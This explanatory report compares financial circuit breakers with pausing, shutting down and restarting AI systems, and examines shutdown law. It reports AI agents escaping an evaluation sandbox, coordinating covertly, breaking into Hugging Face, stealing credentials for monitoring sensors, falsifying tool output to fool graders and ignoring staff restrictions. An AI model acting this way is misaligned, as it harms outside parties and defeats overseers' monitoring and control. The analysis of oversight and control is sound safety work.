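In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue where they trade. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does, so the trading desk does not have sole control over it.

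Cancelling orders alone would not have saved Knight, because its orders turned into trades almost immediately and cancellation does not undo a trade. The router also had to stop sending new orders.

A separate provision of the regulation is much closer to a circuit breaker. Firms must limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat without a person's involvement. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

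The regulation also lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. None of the AI gateways described earlier has a comparable documented rule for closing a circuit when the evidence suggests it should stay open.

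### How a US market-wide halt works

Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced, so a market-wide breaker would probably not have tripped, even though prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight made most of the trades. Market-wide breakers are meant for falls so steep that buyers disappear.

US exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its value at the previous close. A fall of 7% stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the next day.

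The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading firms, describes a program that compares the index with the thresholds every second and sends out a message when the index crosses one. The exchanges then halt trading in more than 9,000 securities, without any official deciding whether to do so.

In March 2020, CME, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, did not receive the automatic halt message. Its staff waited on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after each halt began. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays.

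The restart is automatic too, but gradual. After 15 minutes, each stock's home exchange holds an auction to match buy and sell orders at a single price. Other exchanges wait for that auction before trading the stock. This resembles the half-open state of a software breaker, except that the auction also produces new information about what the stock is now worth.

The thresholds have changed several times. In 1988 the exchanges set the first one at 250 points of the Dow Jones index, which was then a fall of 12%. Share prices rose so much that by October 1997 a higher threshold of 350 points represented a fall of only 4.5%. It tripped that month, and SEC staff later found little sign of a market in trouble. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% threshold, and recovered within minutes, so the exchanges lowered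 the percentages. A fixed count of failures, such as LiteLLM's, becomes too sensitive as traffic grows, just as the fixed point threshold did as share prices rose.

The check also depends on one company. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the index in three data centres, in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but the MWCB Working Group called this a "single point of failure" because no outside organisation maintained a backup. The group recommended an outside backup, and the company said it intended to arrange one. The group rejected using the price of a traded fund instead. One trader's mistake can move a single fund much more easily than it can move 500 stocks. In December 2020, the largest S&P 500 fund jumped from about $365 to $378 and fell back in less than a second after a burst of orders.

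### The four halts of March 2020

As the pandemic spread, the 7% breaker tripped four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market and did no harm. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices fluctuated less from second to second after the auctions. The group's summary overstates the drop in volatility. It puts later volatility at about the level of January 2020, before the crisis, but in the detailed analysis that was true mainly of exchange-traded funds. Volatility in general settled at about the level of other days in the crisis.

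Comparing markets before and after a halt also cannot show what would have happened without one. Markets are often most volatile just after opening, when three of the four halts came. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. It found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and the study's overall conclusion is favourable to the halts.

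The World Federation of Exchanges, whose members operate such halts, reported that on average returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed, according to a release reprinted by DerivSource. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, questioned whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock", according to MIT Sloan. If a pandemic has made shares worth less, a halt delays the fall in prices but does not prevent it.

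### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A fall of 5% in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds that day. On 7 January it hit both again within half an hour of the opening, and that evening the authorities suspended the breaker, which had been in force for four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise prices, delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility.

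One explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell as a threshold approaches because they fear being unable to sell later. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *h* be the chance that a halt will block an investor's later sale, *L* the loss she expects from being locked in, and *c* the cost of selling now at a poor price. She sells early if

**h × L > c**

Suppose selling now costs an investor 0.5% of her investment. If a 15-minute halt would cost her 1%, she sells once the chance of a halt passes 50%. If the halt would instead close the market for the day, and being locked in overnight would cost her 4%, she sells once the chance passes 12.5%. Her sale pushes the price down, which makes a halt more likely for everybody else.

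China's design made both parts of this worse, because the first halt came only two percentage points before the threshold that closed the market for the day. In the United States the gap is 13 points. The US breaker of October 1997 was more like China's, with a first halt at 4.5% and a second at about 7% that closed the market early. The second halt came 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the MWCB Working Group reports a view that the small gap between the two thresholds may have added to the selling.

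*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a breaker. In the model, volatility and trading rose sharply as prices neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The paper's data supported these predictions. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much is investors sharing risk. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined upper price limits on individual stocks. By one measure, the limits' pull on prices grew six-fold when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt, though the study covers only a small group of stocks.

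The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds. The index fell 6.1% on 11 March 2020 but reversed before reaching 7%, and it fell 12.2% on 16 March without reaching 13%. This evidence covers only five days, and on three of them bad overnight news had brought the market most of the way to 7% before it opened. Prices can also become more volatile near a threshold without reaching it, so these observations do not contradict Chen and colleagues' findings. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, where the model above would predict the strongest magnet effect because reaching it closes the market for the day.

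The effect is probably real but dependent on the design, and weak when halts are short and far from closure. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests another remedy, a halt triggered by volatility instead of price, which reduces the effect in its model.

### Breakers for markets of AI agents

Financial authorities have begun to ask whether these tools suit trading by AI. The International Monetary Fund's Global Financial Stability Report of October 2024 advised regulators and exchanges to consider new or modified circuit breakers for markets that AI could make faster and more volatile. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models might act alike under stress and amplify a shock. A halt would give people at those firms time to think, but if they left their models unchanged, the models could place the same orders again when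 trading resumed.

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade services with one another (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety*). They considered the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) will first appear in a network of specialised agents, and suggested keeping such a network in a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside world.

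Their breaker would respond to a local problem by raising the price of transactions or limiting how often particular agents can act, and to a severe one by pausing all non-essential activity. The triggers include a sudden increase in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a high rate of new tools appearing in the network. After a halt, full operation would resume only once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

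Graduated steps are a good idea because they make a false alarm less disruptive. If a mistaken trip only slows a few agents for a minute, the operator can set the threshold low. The weak point is the term "non-essential", because somebody has to decide in advance which agents keep running during a full pause, and every owner will have a reason to claim an exemption.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. A speed limit still partly works against this, because the agent has to slow down. It fails when many agents act together. If each agent may make 60 transactions a minute, a thousand cooperating agents can make 59,000 a minute without any of them reaching the limit. The operator therefore also needs limits per owner. Their proposal makes these possible by tying each agent's identity to a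 legal owner.

The proposal's own remedy is to keep the exact trigger conditions secret and vary them. This might also weaken the magnet effect, because agents could not rush to act before a threshold they did not know. But it gives up the familiarity with the rules that the MWCB Working Group valued. Traders were uncertain during the first halt of March 2020, and that familiarity helped them cope better with the later ones. Agents might also discover a secret threshold by testing it repeatedly. An operator could publish the steps, the length of each pause and the conditions for restarting, and hide only the threshold values.

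Stopping one agent may not stop its work, because agents it has passed tasks to can carry on after it is stopped, much as SMARS kept sending child orders after their parent orders were complete. Tomašev and colleagues want a record of everything an agent has delegated, so that an authorised overseer can stop all of it. The EU's rule that firms must trace each order to its source serves the same purpose.

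The least certain part of the proposal is whether its layers of defence would fail independently. It relies on their failures being largely uncorrelated, yet it also assumes that many agents may be copies of one model and that AI systems will help to oversee them. The studies of AI judges described earlier give reason to doubt this independence. Tomašev and colleagues add that people, or the agents themselves, might take over the central machinery and disable it or use it as a weapon. They have not built or tested the design, and they describe many of its measures as open research problems.

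### What depends on having a price

Several features of financial circuit breakers do not depend on prices, so they can also apply to AI systems. Any system that can count its own actions can have a hard limit at the last point before those actions leave it, an automatic stop after too many repetitions, and a rule that the party being limited may not change the limit. Operators of AI systems can also rehearse halts. US exchanges test their market-wide halts four times a year, and the MWCB Working Group wanted major trading firms to take part at least once a year. Every venue also needs to be connected to the same halt signal, because agents cut off in one market could continue in another, as futures traders did for a minute in Chicago.

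The market-wide trigger is harder to copy for AI systems. A share index combines the judgements of many people who have money at stake, and anyone can check it. The breaker only has to measure how far the index has moved, not judge whether its level is right. A market of AI agents would also have prices, for computing time or a translation, but these could stay steady while the agents did something harmful that none of the buyers minded. Transaction counts would reveal a fault like Knight's, but they would also miss a silent failure.

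The timed restart depends on price even more. A fifteen-minute pause is useful in a share market because people can read the news, reconsider and place new orders, and the auction then shows whether buyers have returned. A pause does not fix a silent failure in an AI model. The proposal's rule that somebody must find out what went wrong before the agents restart is better for such failures.

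## Alerts, pauses and restarts at OpenAI in 2026

Stock markets halt and reopen under fixed rules. When monitoring software at OpenAI raised alarms about AI agents in the summer of 2026, people usually had to decide when to halt and when to restart. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an exception, a monitor that can pause an agent in the middle of a task. The same day, OpenAI found evidence that agents in its own tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

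### A monitor that reads the whole session

OpenAI built the monitor for an internal model that can work for very long periods without supervision. During limited use by staff, the model sometimes ignored restrictions they had set. In one test, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment and then published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it. After several such incidents, OpenAI suspended access to the model.

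Ordinary checks approve or block one action at a time. In another incident, the model worked around a scanner that had blocked it, using steps that could each look acceptable. The new monitor therefore reads the whole session for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. Like a circuit breaker with a manual reset, it can automatically pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

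OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. In one miss, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

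OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before the post. The first version of the system was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less, and says this has not weakened the safeguards.

OpenAI has published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot check that claim. The replay test provides little evidence about false alarms, because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The safeguards may also catch a smaller share of unfamiliar failures, since OpenAI designed them after studying incidents like these. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour.

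### Should the user restart the session?

The value of a pause depends on what the user does next. If the monitor pauses a share *c* of the sessions that contain a serious violation, and users wrongly continue a share *w* of those, then

**share of serious violations stopped = c × (1 − w)**

If *c* is 90% and *w* is 30%, the system stops 63% of serious violations. False alarms probably raise *w*. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a serious violation and the monitor also pauses 1% of the others. 100,000 sessions would then produce 90 justified pauses and 999 false ones. Users would be right to continue after about 11 of every 12 pauses, so many would probably stop reading the alerts closely, much as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road.

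The user has advantages as a judge. She knows what she asked for, including whether she gave the agent permission to delete a folder, and she can answer at once. But she also wants the task finished. She loses time while it is paused, whereas a wrong restart may harm someone else, such as the colleagues whose machines the model tried to enter, and she may not know what those machines contain.

Financial regulators do not let the party that wants to trade control the limit on its own trading, and the EU requires a second function to verify an exception. OpenAI does not mention a second approval when a user continues a paused session. A reasonable compromise would let the user restart alone when the flagged action affects only their own work, and require someone else's approval when the agent has touched other people's systems, credentials or a security boundary. The monitor would have to tell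 these cases apart, but it already has to recognise such boundaries to raise the alarm.

### From the first observation to the last shutdown

The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they shared a service for installing software packages, and some of them used it to leave messages for each other.

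The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Further details come from an outside investigation by researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

| Date | Signal | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
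| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | Security alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call responders | They traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Alert after agents' traffic took the package service down | Incident responders | They took the service offline and made repairs; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
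| 9–13 July | Intrusion into outside systems, including Hugging Face from 11 July | Hugging Face | It cut off the remaining agents on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked on 17 July whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Security alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | They began stopping ExploitGym runs that day |
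| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Incident responders | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely |
| 23–29 July | Further investigation | OpenAI | Shutdowns of the main model and its relatives |

By the time Hugging Face cut them off, the agents had run commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped simultaneously, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably killed them. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have stopped an agent because of the intrusion while it was happening.

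### Alerts without a trip

An alert notifies a person of a problem, while a trip cuts the component off automatically. All the signals OpenAI reports from before 19 July reached someone at the company, but none triggered an automatic stop.

Information did not always reach the people who needed it. In late May a team saw the message board and the internet access. On 27 June responders also recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or its significance.

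The June alert was correct and the responders diagnosed it well, but OpenAI does not explain why they advised against stopping the run. One possible reason is that a hacking test is meant to produce hacking, so the usual signs of an attack may not look alarming. A rule based on the boundary would have been clearer, because agents that are meant to be isolated should exchange no messages, and even one is a fault. Wijk and colleagues counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents in the first three hours of the new message board, which opened on 8 July.

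On 5 July OpenAI paused some evaluations after an outage drew its attention to the problem. Engineers blocked the weakness they had found, removed the shared credential and rebuilt the package service, which also erased the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed two days later. The first agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the outside internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

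The repairs addressed the service but not the agents, so a model trained to be highly persistent went back to a test with many tasks it could not solve. A half-open trial, with a small group of agents under close observation, might have revealed this. But if only one agent in 1,000 finds a way out, a trial of 100 agents has only about a 10% chance of showing it, while a full run of 20,000 is almost certain to. Concentrating the trial on the hardest tasks would improve the odds. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

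The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials against the tool. But an agent that can control the sensors may be able to disable the health check, so the delay also created a risk that the tool would not raise the next alert.

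Stopping everything took ten days. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked away its weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family, which was still handling a little traffic. OpenAI could stop only the versions it knew about, so an effective stop needs an up-to-date list of what is running and where.

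A shutdown also has to remove what the agents leave behind. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model and used material from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access. Shutting down only the first model would not have prevented this. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

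The conditions for a restart became stricter after July. OpenAI now approves each kind of work separately, on condition that its environment, network access and instructions are limited and that it is monitored and reviewed. OpenAI kept ExploitGym off and did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber tests. It has also promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve its return, which suggests that these powers were not clear enough before.

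### What the transcripts mean for detection

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Around 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. None alerted a human, and a search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. One agent posted its call for containment on the message board instead.

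A reporting channel would be easy to add and might help a little, but an operator should not rely on one agent to report another. OpenAI also plans to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Some agents tampered with their own records, falsifying tool output in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and they also wrote about getting past other automated checks, including health checks on OpenAI's systems. The investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people.

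The two investigations seem to disagree about how far the tampering reached. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors receive, but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The statements may refer to different runs. Until that is clear, a breaker should also use measurements the agent cannot alter, such as network records from outside its environment.

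The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain than the message counts. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. AI judges used as live monitors have the same independence problem. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well the company's safeguards worked.

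The main evidence on this question comes from OpenAI itself. It already ran monitors that read a model's chain of thought during much of its training and internal coding, but not during these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the system it had in place by 26 August would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

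This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. But the company made the judgement after the event, and for its investigation it had improved the monitor specifically to find this kind of behaviour. A new kind of misconduct might be harder to detect. A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alert of 27 June.

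### Two thirty-minute limits

OpenAI's technical report gives two 30-minute limits for responding to alarms. First, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. Second, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The blog post of 26 August mentions only the second limit.

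If each step takes the full time, an hour can pass between the monitor's finding and the decision to pause. It also takes time for the monitor to detect the problem and for staff to carry out the stop. At Hugging Face, agents first extracted internal data from a server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and posted working credentials on their message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. A page sent on time could have come too late to prevent the posting. But the agents did not run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, so a one-hour response to the first breach would have prevented most of the intrusion.

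The second limit may matter more for changing what responders must decide than for its speed. In June they could accept that the alert was true and still decide not to stop the run. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless they can show that it is false. If the same rule had applied to the security alert of 19 July, and staff had received the alert at once, they should have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

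The rule still depends on the severity rating, so nobody has to pause anything if the monitor or a member of staff rates an alert too low. OpenAI says it is developing triggers for attempts to get past a boundary and for unauthorised coordination between agents. These triggers would probably have covered the observations of May and June.

### Independent controls and automatic stops

OpenAI concludes in its technical report that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit an attack. It also says companies should expect models to attack the controls themselves. Its plan includes two separate layers of network isolation, one around each agent's environment and one around the wider cluster.

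As with the shop's health check, the second layer adds much less protection if whatever defeats the first also defeats the second. This could happen if the layers share credentials or an administrator account. It could also happen if agents share a message board, because an agent that finds a way past both layers can tell the others.

Monitoring a whole session catches a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps, but in July the sequence ran across hundreds of sessions. One agent found credentials, others used them, and still others coordinated the work. Each transcript on its own might raise only a moderate alarm. A breaker for a large group of agents should therefore also monitor the group as a whole, for example by counting contacts between agents that should not communicate. OpenAI plans to add more network and workload sensors, as well as decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches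 them.

As of 26 August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covered all other tool use. This closed the gap that had left the July evaluations unmonitored, though Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The requirement did not cover weaker models, but OpenAI aimed to extend it to every model that has tools.

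Stopping an experiment was less automatic than raising an alert. Staff who receive a page can end an experiment, and OpenAI was developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or test. It was also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered a page within a short time. OpenAI describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems as an end goal but gives no date.

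Automatically stopping a run when nobody answers a page would protect against a sleeping or overloaded responder. It would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff answered and let the run continue. A fully automatic stop would have changed it if the threshold had covered agents probing the network, but it would also sometimes interrupt legitimate tests that had been running for days. If the system paused agents instead of ending them, a false alarm would delay the run by hours rather than destroy it. In an evaluation, no customer is waiting for an answer, so that delay is minor compared with another intrusion.

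## Who may stop an AI system and who may restart it

In August 2026, OpenAI promised to clarify who inside the company may pause a risky activity and who may approve resuming it. Governments face the same two questions for the whole industry. In June, the US government had caused Anthropic to withdraw two models, although Congress had passed no law on stopping AI systems.

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that stopping a machine depends on institutions as much as on a switch. Perez begins with the red button beside an escalator, where the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. With an AI agent,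 people may also disagree about whether there is a danger, who has permission to act and whether stopping is safe.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, only to selected cyber-defence and infrastructure organisations, according to Perez. In Fable 5, classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) diverted questions touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Like Salesforce's soft failover, this redirected one request at a time, but the trigger was the subject of the question rather than an error.

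On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models for foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding and has not published the order. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

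The government had a reasonable case for acting before any harm occurred, because help with a biological weapon could do damage that stopping the model later would not undo. But withdrawing the model would protect people very little if attackers could get the same help from another public model. Settling the dispute requires knowing how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do, and outsiders can't judge that without a published finding.

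Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Before that, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The classifier is good evidence that Anthropic had repaired the known fault, but weak evidence that no other bypass existed. A staged return reduces the risk from other bypasses, because fewer people can exploit one that appears early.

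For a customer, an order like this is a common-cause failure. If the shop's support chat had run on Fable 5, a second host for the same model would not have helped, because Anthropic withdrew the model. The shop would have needed a model that the order did not cover. The order could also have slowed the repair, since it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models the company had to fix.

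OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month, complying under protest with a government request. Perez attributes the government's influence in that case to voluntary agreements. An executive order signed shortly before the Fable directive recognised the risks of advanced AI, but it did not specify who may order a company to halt a model, and it stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval before release.

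### The EU's stop button and NIST's voluntary guidance

The EU's AI Act has a rule on stopping high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but it does not apply yet. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

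The organisation using the system chooses the people who oversee it, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires them to have the necessary competence, training and authority. They need no particular evidence to stop the system, since Article 14 lets them decide against using it in any situation. If the organisation has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article specifies who may turn the system back on.

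Article 14 contains a two-person rule only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching a face from a camera. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not cover restarting an AI, but a similar one could.

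Article 15 allows a provider to make a system robust through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but it does not require a fallback. The lack of a requirement hardly matters for a program that ranks job applications, because recruiters can read the applications themselves. But a system that balances the load on a power grid may have no safe state unless something can take over from it. For such systems, the stop button in Article 14 probably requires a fallback in practice.

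The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet oblige any company to provide a stop button.

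In the United States, the nearest general equivalent is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Under MANAGE 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. This condition covers more than outages and would include the shop's wrong refund advice.

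NIST's accompanying playbook also suggests setting thresholds for deactivation, keeping the evidence, finding the root cause and deciding the criteria for restarting the system. This is a good outline of a restart procedure, but companies can ignore it without penalty.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

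The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to use these powers after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. First it would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
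- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

Three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, although Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as applying when a model causes catastrophic harm. This is a strength of the bill, since the government could act on a warning sign. But the company would usually hold the evidence of concealment or of an unintended goal, and it would have 15 days to report an incident. The Hugging Face intrusion was over in less than a week. DHS could act sooner only if it learned of an incident in another way.

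The bill might not have covered that intrusion anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the agents were running a test on a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that agents loose on the internet are no longer in the "controlled environment" that the bill uses to define one kind of test. The other exclusion is harder to get around, because an unreleased model has no outside customers and earns nothing. DHS would have to update the definitions every year and could perhaps close this gap when it does.

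The bill would probably not have authorised the Fable 5 order either. Someone had bypassed the safeguards, but a bypass alone is not one of the four incidents unless DHS read "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" very broadly.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. If a model earns $20 million a day, a mistaken order could cost about $140 million over the seven days before DHS's deadline.

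The maximum fine for defying an order is also $20 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue from the model, that is about 15 times the model's daily revenue. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from the model would lose more by obeying than it would pay in fines, so the fine alone would not deter the largest developers. They would still have other reasons to obey, since the attorney general could take them to court.

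An order must be proportionate to the incident. DHS must consider requiring companies to have graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. DHS must also weigh the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill lets DHS decide not to require graduated measures, so companies might never have to arrange a backup.

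TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about how an ordered shutdown would affect businesses that rely on a model. The company shutting down the model would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", possibly after the model had stopped. A business like the shop would still need its own breaker and fallback.

The bill is much less detailed about restarting. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its records, which would help an investigation, and DHS must verify that the company has complied. But the bill sets no end date for an order, no test the model must pass and no procedure for a gradual return. After the first week, a company that had fixed the fault would have to rely on the court or on DHS's willingness to lift the order.

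Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot switch off their copies.

### Company or government

The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require developers of advanced models sold in the United States to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

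A company has good reasons to want this power for itself. Its engineers know the system best and can stop it within minutes without consulting two other officials. It also knows which hospitals or power companies depend on the model. But the company loses money while the model is off. It may also doubt an alarm that outsiders would take more seriously, as when OpenAI's responders let a hacking test continue in June 2026. DHS would not lose revenue, but it would know less and probably act later.

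If the company and the agency can each order a stop, the AI system can still be stopped when the company hesitates or the agency is slow. This makes mistaken stops more common, so it works best when there is a good fallback. If either could also approve a restart alone, one mistaken approval would be enough to restart the system too early, so there is a case for requiring both to agree after a serious incident.

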